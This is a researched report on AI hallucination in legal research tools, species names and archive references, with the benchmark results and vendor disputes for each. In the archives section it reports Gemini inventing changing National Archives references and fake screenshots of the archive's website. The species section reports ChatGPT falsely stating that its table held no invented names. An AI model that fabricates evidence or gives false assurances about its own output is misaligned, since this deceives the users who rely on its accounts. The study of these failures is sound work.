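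Most quick checks miss this error. A lookup finds *Lopez*, and a text search finds *Arturo D.* inside it. A citator entry for *Lopez* lists only later decisions, so it would not show how *Lopez* affected an older case. The checker has to read far enough into *Lopez* to learn the outcome, or think to run the citator on *Arturo D.* instead. For other answers, even reading the cited source was not enough, because a different case had superseded it.

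Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, which made these errors harder to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second step and left out any case flagged as bad law. This would remove citations from the claims that most needed checking.

The researchers print 20 faulty answers as examples. None relies on an invented case, though one Westlaw answer includes an invented paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. The results do not separate invented sources from misread ones, so they can't show how many inventions retrieval prevented outright and how many it turned into misgrounded claims.

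Retrieval helps a lawyer who reads every cited source, because there are fewer errors and the sources are one click away. It may help much less if the lawyer only confirms that each case exists. In 100 answers, GPT-4 would produce 43 bad ones and Lexis+ AI 17. If, for illustration, 30 of GPT-4's bad answers cited invented cases and none of Lexis+ AI's did, looking up the citations would leave 13 undetected bad answers from GPT-4 and 17 from Lexis+ AI. Lexis+ AI leaves more undetected bad answers than GPT-4 whenever lookups would expose more than 26 of GPT-4's 43. Westlaw's tool does so whenever they would expose more than 10.

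That lawyer might still prefer Lexis+ AI, which gives more answers that hold up after the lookups. But retrieval seems to reduce the number of errors while making the average error take more work to find. This is partly because it removes errors that were easy to find, and partly because it attaches real citations to claims that would otherwise have had fake ones.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the paper, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not cover Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that it had never intended Ask Practical Law AI for case law research. The objection was fair, since the paper had quoted the "nearly zero" claim against a product the executive had not been talking about. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according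 to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. He suggested that the researchers had used kinds of questions the tool rarely or never receives. Both sets of figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. However, only the vendors know what lawyers ask, and Dahn's post gave no data that an outsider could check.

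LexisNexis also reported a much lower rate from its own analysis and pointed out that it had released a new version in late April, after the tests. By 1 June, it was citing the study in its marketing to claim that Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product (*Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, 2024).

Much of the dispute was over what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis explained that a "linked" citation is one that a user can open, so it was promising that the source exists. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. Dahn's "nearly zero" likewise referred, in context, to made-up case names and statutes.

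In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Dahn argued that a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer will notice the problem when reading the source. He wrote that lawyers already use textbooks this way, checking the law itself before relying on it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They and Dahn disagree mostly about how many lawyers will read the sources. Dahn reported that most lawyers the company consulted before launch said they would always verify an AI answer.

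He also conceded that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer. This is sound advice, but lawyers have less reason to follow it as the tools improve. With the costs assumed earlier, checking at a 1% error rate saves only 9 per answer, and reading a decision properly will often cost more than that.

### Later evidence

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a legal retrieval tool. In the autumn of 2024, 127 law students in Michigan and Minnesota were asked to complete six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool made by vLex. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. According to vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025),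 work done with Vincent AI contained far fewer hallucinations than work done with o1-preview, and fewer than unaided work. vLex has an interest in that result, but it is plausible, since people misstate cases too. The trial measured what students handed in, so it is better evidence of how useful such tools are than of how often their raw answers are wrong.

The testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions from large law firms to three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI, and collected the answers in July 2025. *VLAIR* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 80% for both the legal tools and ChatGPT. On the overall score, which also covers sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. The legal tools beat ChatGPT by six points on source quality, which suggests a specialised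 database still helped.

Graders gave each answer up to three points, and one with minor misinterpretations could still earn two, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers were wrong. Nobody can therefore convert the scores into a hallucination rate and compare it with the 2024 figures. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex agreed to but then withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). As a result, the Vals AI report does not cover the products at the centre of the earlier dispute.

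In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs that a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had drafted with one of those products, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel. Howe was challenging an increase in his client's sentence for leading a drug operation. His main brief claimed that the court had reversed such an increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The brief also cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded the point. Three quotations attributed to real authorities did not appear in them.

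The judges' first clue was the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found the false quotations when they read the briefs closely, and Howe then admitted that he had not properly verified the draft, though he had spent six hours on it. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal. It also cited Magesh and colleagues to warn lawyers that tools from trusted providers can be inaccurate. *Farris* is the kind of situation in which Dahn expected lawyers to read the sources. A single case can't show how often they do, but the same errors would have been easier to miss in a brief with an ordinary file name.

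Such errors are common among the AI hallucinations that courts catch. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

### Error rates today

The most recent figures on case law come from tests of general models, and they measure narrower things than the 2024 study did. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the volume and page. The rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025 and has since replaced. If errors were independent, a document with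 ten citations from GPT-5.1 would contain at least one hallucinated citation about half the time. Newer models also cited more cases per document and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

Demir tested how language models respond when the right authority is missing, as it is when a search fails. Demir gave each model a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and asked it to choose the matching holding from a list or answer that none fitted. None fitted in 1,670 of the 5,314 items. Six general language models still picked a holding in between 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model) and 86% (GPT-4o-mini, from 2024) of those items. These were small, inexpensive models with little or no reasoning, so the leading models may do considerably better.

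AI can take over some of the reading. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It caught 84% of all the errors and 83% of the misrepresented holdings, much more than a lookup could. But its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. The proportion would probably be higher on ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test, where about a quarter of the citations had one. A person would still have to read the decision behind each alarm.

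No independent study appears to have measured how often the current Westlaw and Lexis tools make misgrounded claims. The old range of 17% to 33% is probably too high for them, given how much models have improved, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Studies are lacking partly because of restricted access, since LexisNexis's terms forbade automated queries at the time of the 2024 study, and partly because checking takes so much work. A program can count invented citations by comparing them with an index, but Magesh and colleagues had to enter their questions by hand and have experts check roughly 800 answers against the law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls for more demanding tests of whether each authority supports the specific claim in the relevant court and at the relevant date. Those tests would measure the right thing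 but take even more expert time.

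## Invented names of plants, animals and microbes

Nobody keeps a complete list of the plant names published over more than 250 years, so a botanist who searches a large database for a name and finds nothing cannot be fairly sure that the name does not exist. A lawyer can be fairly sure that a case does not exist if a search of a large legal database fails to find it.

### What makes a name official

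The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN), which sets the rules for animal names, distinguish taxonomy from nomenclature. Taxonomy is the science of working out which groups of organisms exist. Nomenclature is the system of names for those groups, with quasi-legal rules for forming and using them. A chatbot's claim about a species can therefore be false because the organism doesn't exist or because the name doesn't.

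A name becomes official when an author publishes it in the way the rules require. For a new plant species today, the publication must include a name in Latin form and a description or a statement of what sets the plant apart. It must also identify a type, normally a dried specimen in a named collection, which fixes what the name refers to. Botanists write the author after the name, as in *Hieracium shoolbredii* E.S.Marshall, so readers know whose publication to look for. To show that a name is invented, a checker has to establish that no such publication exists, which takes more work for some kinds of organism than for others.

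Bacterial names are the easiest to check. In 1980 bacteriologists drew up a list of approved names and dropped every older name that was not on it. A new name now becomes official through publication in the *International Journal of Systematic and Evolutionary Microbiology* and entry in registries such as the List of Prokaryotic Names with Standing in Nomenclature, according to the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*. A checker who doesn't find a name in these sources has little left to search. Zoologists have an official register, ZooBank, but most animal names predate 2012, when the rules began to require its use, and the requirement covers only works published electronically.

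Plants have no global register of names. The Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh coordinates the World Flora Online Plant List, a consensus list of the world's vascular plants and bryophytes (mosses and their relatives). Its staff write that an author may have published a name correctly even though no public database lists it. Anyone writing a monograph, a full account of one plant group, therefore has to trace every name in the literature to its original place of publication. Names that were never validly published take a lot of time to sort out. Most of these errors come from handwritten specimen labels and from scanning software that misreads print.

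Software can do only part of this tracing. In *AI-assisted taxonomic publishing*, published in the animal taxonomy journal *Zootaxa*, Yin (2026) points out that language models cannot parse historical literature that nobody has digitised. Somebody has to read it on paper, and there are too few taxonomists for the work they already have.

### A poppy from a translation program

The Edinburgh staff found a new source of false names through an online discussion about exchanging seeds. The seeds supposedly came from a new species of Himalayan blue poppy relative, *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis*. The staff traced the name to the page for *Meconopsis balangensis* var. *atrata* on iplant.cn, a Chinese botanical website. The page gave that scientific name correctly and in full, along with the plant's Chinese common name. When Google's software translated the page into English, it turned the common name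 into something that looked like Latin. The ending *-ensis* usually marks a place of origin, so the result reads as "the *Meconopsis* from Jiajin Mountain". Somebody took it for a real name, and other people began to repeat it.

Nobody in this chain was especially careless. The Chinese site made no mistake, and the staff concede that a non-specialist might say the same of the translation software. The staff could trace the error because the page with the true name was still online in December 2024. When a chatbot invents a name in a private conversation, there is no such page to find.

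The staff call such inventions "zombie names" because false names keep coming back and wasting researchers' time once they are in circulation. A web search can make this worse. After the seed discussion, a person or a model with retrieval could have looked up *Meconopsis jiajinshanensis* and found gardeners using the name as if it were real.

### Real names for the wrong plant

The episode led the staff to test what they call version 3 of ChatGPT. The test is now old, and they said at the time that it was not a serious assessment. They gave ChatGPT the English names of 30 British plants in the daisy family and asked for the scientific names. Some answers were obviously made up, so they asked again, with an instruction not to make up any names. ChatGPT produced a new table, with a statement that it contained no invented names. The staff judged that more than half of the names were still guesses.

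Many of the guesses were crude. Beacons Hawkweed became *Hieracium beaconsense*, a name that has never existed, and Fleshy-leaved Hawkweed became "*Hieracium fleshy-leaved*". Others happened to match real names. For Wide-stalked Dandelion, ChatGPT offered *Taraxacum platycarpum*, apparently because *platy-* suggests something broad. That species exists, but it grows only in Japan and Korea. The British plant is *Taraxacum euryphyllum*. Dandelions and hawkweeds have thousands of published names between them, so a plausible Latin adjective often matches one. ChatGPT also left out the author citations that normally follow scientific names, which made a match even easier.

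Looking up *Taraxacum platycarpum* confirms only that the name is real, as with a misgrounded legal citation. To catch the error, the checker has to know the plant or at least look up where the species grows.

More recent systems still make this kind of mistake. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, describes a camera-trap photograph taken in Colombia in May 2026. Given the picture, the location and a description of the animal, a general-purpose model proposed *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a mammal whose known range does not include Colombia. An expert, Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, identified the animal as a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. A range map would have shown the error in a minute, but if the model had proposed a wrong species that does live in Colombia, only someone who knows the animals could have caught it.

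### Testing models on names that do not exist

Measuring how often models fabricate species names takes a lot of work if an expert has to research each answer. Researchers can avoid this by inventing names and asking models about them. Because they know the species don't exist, they know that any confident description of one is wrong. Developers can also use invented names in training to teach a model to say that it does not know.

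*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) swapped words between real names to make invented ones such as *Penapis lusitanica*. It tested 13 models on 2,000 invented names each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, using prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. Across the four kinds of name, the models accepted between 11% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 95% (Mistral 7B) of the invented names as real. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably do much better.

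All 13 models accepted invented names of species and medicines more readily than those of shops, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the species and medicines but only 19% of the others. One possible reason, based on the Helmholtz Centre page, is that species names follow such a rigid format that even a newly coined one should look right at a glance. However, the comparison is imperfect because the researchers had language models write the other names and filtered them differently.

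A few of the "nonexistent" species may be real, as ChatGPT's dandelion was. Bang and colleagues checked them only against ITIS, a database of about 145,000 taxonomic records, while biologists have named well over a million species. Most random pairings match no named species, so such errors can hardly explain acceptance rates of 60% or more, but they matter more for a model that scores close to zero. A test on bacteria can avoid the problem by checking names against the bacterial registries.

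A low acceptance rate can also reflect over-abstention, where a model declines to answer many questions, including ones it could have answered correctly. Bang and colleagues also asked 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. The table compares the two results for six of the models.

| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Declined answerable questions |
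|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 20% |
| Mistral Nemo | 91% | 1% |

Of the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the later one declined far fewer questions about real names but accepted far more invented ones. Claude 3 Sonnet did badly on both measures, so the trade-off does not always hold.

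The questions in HalluLens take for granted that the species exists. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, instead gave models an explicit way out. They invented 200 names, 50 in each of four styles:

- pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field";
- Latin-looking inventions, such as *Solispira lumina*;
- a real genus with an invented second word, such as *Mycobacterium ferrum*;
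- an invented genus with a real second word, such as *Temporibacter coli*.

Münch and colleagues asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive. They instructed the models to answer "NA" if the name was not a real or recognised bacterial species, or if they had no information about it. They counted any other rating as a hallucination.

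Across all 57 models, 34% of the responses claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist, but the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. The best model, gpt-5-nano, claimed knowledge of one name in 200, and the larger gpt-5 claimed knowledge of five. The worst was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Allowing a model to answer "NA" did not always help. Llama 3 8B claimed knowledge of 98% of the names under a short prompt without that option and 97.5% under a longer one with it. The rate fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each rating, in terms such as the number of scientific articles and complete genomes.

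When Münch and colleagues asked 22 of the models about 3,884 real, well-documented species, gpt-5-nano and gpt-4 answered "NA" about twice as often as the others. So the model that was best at rejecting invented species also rejected more real ones. This is hard to interpret because the prompt let "NA" mean either "this species does not exist" or "I know nothing about it". The second answer may be honest, but someone checking whether a name is real cannot tell which one "NA" means.

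This limits how useful such a model would be for screening names. Suppose an ecological report lists 1,000 species, ten of them invented, and a model flags all ten but also 4% of the real ones. Of the 50 flags the checker must investigate, 40 are false alarms. Halving the error rate on real species would still leave two false alarms for every invented one. The checker can easily resolve each flag for bacteria by using the registry, but for plants each one could require the long search through old literature.

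Like Dasu and colleagues' requests for nonexistent software packages, these two tests measure only how readily a model accepts an invented name. The Edinburgh test measured how often a model invents names itself, but it covered only 30 plants and one early chatbot. Münch and colleagues also asked only for a rating, so a model that claimed "limited" knowledge might have added nothing false if asked to describe the organism.

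### Rare facts about real species

Other tests use real species and measure ordinary errors. He, Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote PTTB-600, a Chinese-language benchmark of 600 questions on plant taxonomy, described in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600*. One researcher drafted the questions and answers, and three colleagues with doctorates in the subject reviewed them. In May 2026 the team tested 31 models or modes (some models ran both with and without extended reasoning).

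| Questions | Number | Scores of the six best models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary specialist knowledge | 300 | 97% to 99% |
| Long-tail knowledge | 100 | 63% to 90% |

The remaining 200 questions, on general knowledge, were too easy to separate the models, and none of the 31 missed more than three. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on the long-tail questions, and the other five scored between 63% and 71%.

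The question format might explain part of the drop, but not all of it. All the long-tail questions required the model to produce a name with no options to choose from, but so did 190 of the 300 ordinary specialist questions. The six best models each missed at most nine of those 300, so they got at least 95% of the ordinary fill-in questions right.

The long-tail set also includes familiar names. The researchers built it as a stress test, and many questions describe a plant by a few fine details from an identification key. One of the most-missed answers was *Laurus*, the genus of the common bay tree, which the question described by its flower parts and number of stamens. Every model can produce the name, but few texts connect it with those details. All 31 models missed *Ostericum*, a genus in the carrot family, and typically offered another real genus from that family. Because these answers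 are real names for the wrong plant, the benchmark mostly measures misidentification rather than how often models invent names. It also gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

Extended reasoning helped in all 11 model families where the team could compare results with and without it, adding between 20 and 65 correct answers, mainly on the harder questions. Davidson and colleagues found no such gain when GPT 5.4 had to judge facts it had barely learned. The results probably differ because a model can combine several clues to narrow down a genus, but cannot work out by reasoning whether somebody once published a particular name.

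*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models on 21,955 species from the Red List, the main international register of extinction risk. The models averaged 94.9% on multiple-choice questions about classification, from kingdom down to family. When asked for a species' official risk category, such as Vulnerable or Endangered, they averaged 27.2%, and the best model, GPT-4.1, got 42.8%. Guessing evenly among the six main categories would score about 17%. The models also listed countries for each species, and 77% of those countries were wrong.

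Uryu reads the contrast as a gap between knowledge and reasoning that may be built into the models, but a simpler explanation seems more likely. The first word of a species name is its genus, which determines its family and every higher rank, so a model can answer the classification questions without knowing anything about the species. It could place the invented beetle *Bembidion tarvosense* in the right family just as easily. The risk category differs between species in the same genus, which makes it a long-tail fact. The models also had to state it without seeing the evidence behind it, which tests recall more than judgement. Uryu excluded models specialised for reasoning, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

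The 27.2% is less alarming than it looks, because a wrong category is easy to catch. Assessing a major group of species for the Red List often takes experts two to five years, but anyone can look up a species' published category for free, and so could a model with search. All these tests made the models answer from memory. With search, error rates would probably fall a lot wherever a good index exists, as it does for risk categories and bacterial names. For an obscure plant name, a search that finds nothing would leave the model in the same position as the botanist.

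### Invented species in papers and databases

The Edinburgh staff warned that many thousands of false names could enter the literature within a few years. So far there are few documented cases of an AI-invented species in a published paper or a scientific database.

In January 2026, No Breakthroughs' *Fishy Text in Research Articles* reported that Latin species names had appeared in papers on unrelated medical subjects. At least 20 papers contained the name of a small fish, *Parazacco spilurus*, including a study of firefighters' ankle injuries where it filled a whole row of a table. Some papers mentioned *Utetheisa kong*, a moth that does not exist. The firefighter study also referred to "homo sapiens protective equipment", where a table had "personal protective equipment". This suggests faulty translation or paraphrasing software, but nobody has confirmed the cause. *Scientific Reports*,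 which published the firefighter study, said it would investigate.

The names in these papers are stray text, and none of the papers claimed to have found a moth. A reader needs no expertise to see that the name of a fish does not belong in a table about ankles, but reviewers and editors missed these names, which suggests that nobody read those passages carefully. A false name in a list of 200 beetles would be far harder to notice.

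Other cases involve pictures. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) documents a second AI-generated mantis on iNaturalist, a website where the public records sightings of wildlife. The first had impossible anatomy, but the second was much more plausible. Its uploader claimed to have found it in a Malaysian forest, according to Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code*. Anderson, who has identified more than 26,000 records on the site, noticed that the head, antennae and markings matched no mantis he knew. The site has removed the record. Ryan also describes a user who innocently asked an AI tool to touch up a photograph of a bird. The edited picture was treated as the first record of the red-winged blackbird in Brazil until someone noticed the error.

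Anderson expects that the scientific literature will eventually have a case of AI fakery, which implies that he did not know of one in mid-2026. There may be hardly any cases, or nobody may have looked for them, since biology has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who gains by exposing a false citation, and years may pass before any specialist reads a name in an environmental report.

Biology journals receive fabricated references. *Phantom references and the peer-review crisis* (Kharchenko, Korneyev and Filimonova, 2026) describes a manuscript on North African insects submitted to the journal *Zoodiversity*. Many specialists were too busy to review it, and the two who did approved it. During a final technical check, the production editor noticed that many recent references had no working digital identifier, and found that a substantial share of them did not exist. One article cited as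 a work on insect ecology was actually about weeds in legume crops.

The editors now recommend that reviewers look up three to five references per manuscript. This catches at least one invented reference 88% to 97% of the time if half of them are invented, and 49% to 67% of the time if one in five is. A single invented species would almost always go undetected, because this check does not cover species names.

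### Registers, warnings and rules

Royal Botanic Garden Edinburgh staff argue against deleting zombie names from their plant list because, once a botanist has shown that a name is false, nobody should have to work it out again. If the list keeps each name with a warning, the next person who comes across it can simply look it up. This avoids the repeated work that Ma described in scientific papers, but someone still has to do the full search the first time, and a model can produce new names much faster than botanists can trace them.

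The staff believe the only real solution is an official global register of scientific names, which botanists have resisted for many years. If a name counted only once it was in the register, one failed lookup would be enough to reject it, as with bacteria. That would work immediately for new names. For old ones, botanists would have to enter everything already published or, like the bacteriologists, drop whatever they left out. Someone would also need to confirm that each entry comes from a real publication, or people could abuse the register as attackers abuse software registries, by claiming names that models tend to invent. The register would not catch *Taraxacum platycarpum*, which would be listed because it is a real species.

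Giving a model access to a plant list might stop it from inventing names, but the staff point out that people would still use other models that invent them. Yin proposes that taxonomists who write with AI use language models to check a manuscript's format, internal consistency and compliance with the naming rules, use ordinary database queries to search for names and literature, and have experts interpret the historical sources. The model would then do work that an author can check by reading the manuscript. This saves no time on the old literature, which takes the most work to check.

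*Synthetic Species* (2026) calls on the ICZN to ban AI-generated images from taxonomic practice. The rules for naming animals allow an author, in special circumstances, to name a species from photographs without keeping a specimen, so a convincing fake could in principle support an official name. A ban would make the offence clear, but it would not help anyone detect fakes or cover members of the public who upload sightings. Ryan reports that the bird specialist Alexander Lees and colleagues want websites to authenticate uploaded images and check their metadata, and iNaturalist has added tools for flagging AI-generated content.

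Requiring a preserved specimen would do more than banning images, because later checkers could examine it. Ryan tells of a yellow butterfly with blue spots that a London collector described in the early 1700s and Linnaeus accepted as a species in 1763. The specimen was still in the British Museum when the entomologist Johann Christian Fabricius inspected it and saw that somebody had painted on the spots.

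## Invented archive references and obscure history

Most archival documents exist as a single copy, so a reference to one is harder to check than a plant name, which a reader can confirm at any library with the right journal. In late 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives in Geneva cover more than 160 years of humanitarian work, warned researchers about references that chatbots had made up. Its *Important notice* lists invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. Vergano (2025), in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two of the inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

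The best-known figure on the scale of the problem comes from the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT writes about 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Sarah Falls, who runs its work with researchers, gave Vergano the figure. Neither Vergano's article nor the library's own 2026 post on the subject explains how staff made the estimate. They presumably went by the style of the emails, which is an unreliable test. When somebody asked the UK's National Archives for a similar count of freedom of information requests, it replied that it could not tell which ones involved AI.

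The 15% also counts questions that a chatbot wrote, and only some of those cite something nonexistent. Other people copy an invented reference into an email they write themselves. The estimate therefore shows that staff see a lot of AI-written email, but it is a poor measure of how many searches are for records that don't exist.

### Why a missing record is hard to rule out

Falls told Vergano that for her staff "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". A conventional book can be checked in minutes because it is recorded in many places. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* describes how the reference librarian Eddie Kristan looks for a title in his own library's catalogue, then in WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. A home-made magazine might be missing from both, but if a supposedly ordinary book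 is missing, he suspects AI.

Archives rarely have a list of their individual documents. Hindi's *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future* (2026) explains that archivists often describe a collection only by box or folder, and that most of the contents have not been digitised. A catalogue may list a box of correspondence from a certain decade without listing the individual letters. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *Looping Back* attributes such practices largely to a chronic lack of money and technical skill. A checker can therefore use the catalogue to find where a letter would be, but somebody has to open the box to see whether it is there.

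Suppose a letter, if it exists, is equally likely to be in any of *N* boxes. A researcher would search (*N* + 1)/2 boxes on average to find a real letter, but all *N* to establish that an invented one isn't there. With 40 boxes, that is 20.5 boxes for the real letter and 40 for the invented one.

A letter missing from all 40 boxes may still be real. Staff may have misfiled it or not yet catalogued its collection, or another institution may hold it. The table shows what happens as the share of requests for invented letters rises, assuming that one real letter in ten is outside the 40 boxes.

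| Share of requests for real letters | Boxes opened per request | Boxes opened per letter found | Chance that the letter exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 30 | 47% |
| 50% | 31 | 69 | 9% |
| 10% | 38 | 425 | 1% |

From the first row to the second, the work per request rises by less than a third, but the work per letter found more than doubles. The last column improves for the archivist, because an empty search is better evidence of fabrication when fabrications are common. Emilia Marcyk of the Michigan State University Libraries used to work in conditions something like those in the first row. She told WKAR, in *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*, that before ChatGPT she could be fairly certain that a source somebody asked her for existed, even if it was hard to get hold of. Now, when she can't find one, she can only tell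 people where she would expect it to be and that it isn't there.

Falls expects the Library of Virginia to limit the time its staff spend verifying references. In the example, staff who stopped after 10 boxes would save a lot of work on invented letters but would miss three-quarters of the real ones. In practice, archivists would do better because they start with the most likely boxes. Even so, any limit means some people with genuine references will hear that staff found nothing.

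### What staff do with a doubtful reference

In 2023 a researcher asked the Library of Virginia for a journal article from the 1970s. The journal, issue and date were real, and the supposed author was a noted legal historian. The article wasn't in the printed or digital journal, but the request could still have referred to a real article, because people often garble their references. Rebecca Schneider, one of the two librarians who handled the request, had once worked out that a reader asking for *Chicago in Black and White* wanted *The Devil in the White City*.

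In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), Schneider describes the continued search for an article through online indexes, JSTOR, WorldCat, printed bibliographies and the endnotes of other books by the article's named author. Schneider finally went back to the only place that cited the article, a 300-word post on a news website, and recognised the repetitive style of ChatGPT. Two of the post's three sources were fictional.

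Reading the post carefully took a few minutes and helped more than searching all the catalogues. Where a reference came from is often the easiest thing to check, and the archivist can use it to work out which row of the table applies before anyone opens a box. But people don't always say where they found a reference. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, written for staff of a Canadian library chat service, recommends asking how the person found out about the source, since asking whether it came from ChatGPT can make people defensive. It also recommends using a search engine to confirm that the source exists before looking for a copy. This works for a journal article but not for a letter that nobody has catalogued.

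Several institutions now ask the public to do the first check. The National Archives' *Make a records enquiry* tells people to look up any AI-generated document reference in the catalogue before writing. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose which ones came from AI. The ICRC recommends consulting its online catalogue and published scholarship that cites its files. Such a check takes the enquirer little effort and can immediately expose an invented catalogue number, but it can't expose an invented letter attached to a real box number.

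A chatbot can also replace each failed reference with another. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My 'methodology' was a series of errors* describes how Google's Gemini told a user, Ms James, that Francis Beaton's will was proved in March 1652, and gave a National Archives reference for it. Gemini changed the reference several times and produced fake screenshots of the archive's website. Each new reference took Gemini seconds to produce and gave James another place to look. When she asked how it had found the will, Gemini replied that it had not used a database, a search engine or the catalogue.

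Some people don't accept that a record is missing. Alison Macrina of the Library Freedom Project told 404 Media that, in early results from its survey of librarians about AI, patrons get defensive about chatbot recommendations and seem to trust them over librarians. She gave no figures. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* reports that Falls has met the same disbelief, but its source, Vergano's article, does not quote her on this. The ICRC evidently expects suspicion, because it states in its notice that a failed search does not mean it is withholding information.

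Archives cannot easily answer that suspicion. A librarian can show a doubter a journal's real contents page, but an archivist has no equivalent for a letter. Archives also keep some records closed. The ICRC will not release its files from 1976 to 1985 until 2035, so nobody outside can check an invented reference to a 1980 memo before then. An honest archivist can only report where staff searched, which is less satisfying than the exact date and box number a chatbot gives.

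### When the boxes are out of reach

How hard a record is to check also depends on whether anyone can get to it. In 2026 the ICRC began digitising tens of millions of records, including 36 million index cards on prisoners of war and civilian internees of the Second World War. In January it started withdrawing series from its reading room, one after another. It now accepts requests about people held in the Second World War, the Spanish Civil War or the years between the world wars only once a year. It no longer gives personal help with its First World War website or answers individual requests about its audiovisual archives.

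These restrictions affect anyone trying to check a chatbot's claim, although AI did not cause them. A family that received an invented reference to a prisoner's file in February 2026 would have to wait until January 2027 even to submit a request, while the chatbot would answer as quickly as before.

The ICRC plans to put the digitised records on a single online platform by the end of 2027, which should make many checks easier. Scanning alone won't produce a list of every letter, but AI might help to write one. The Rockefeller Archive Center's post predicts that AI will automate work that archives could never afford, and suggests that the debate is moving from what archives can do to what they should do. Current models are reasonably good at part of the cataloguing work. RISE, at the University of Basel, tests them on extracting bibliographic details from digitised historical pages, and the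 best runs of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 83 out of 100. A catalogue with errors at that level would still help people find real letters, but it would contain some false entries that looked official.

### How well models know obscure history

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on specialist history without letting them look anything up. The questions come from the Seshat Global History Databank, which since 2011 has recorded what scholars know about past societies. The benchmark uses about 36,000 of its records, covering some 600 societies, mostly from 4000 BCE to 1850 CE.

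Each question is about whether a society had a particular feature, such as writing, in a given period. The model has to answer "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The two "inferred" answers are for cases where researchers rely on indirect evidence because direct evidence is thin or missing. A correct answer therefore depends on both the fact and the strength of the evidence for it.

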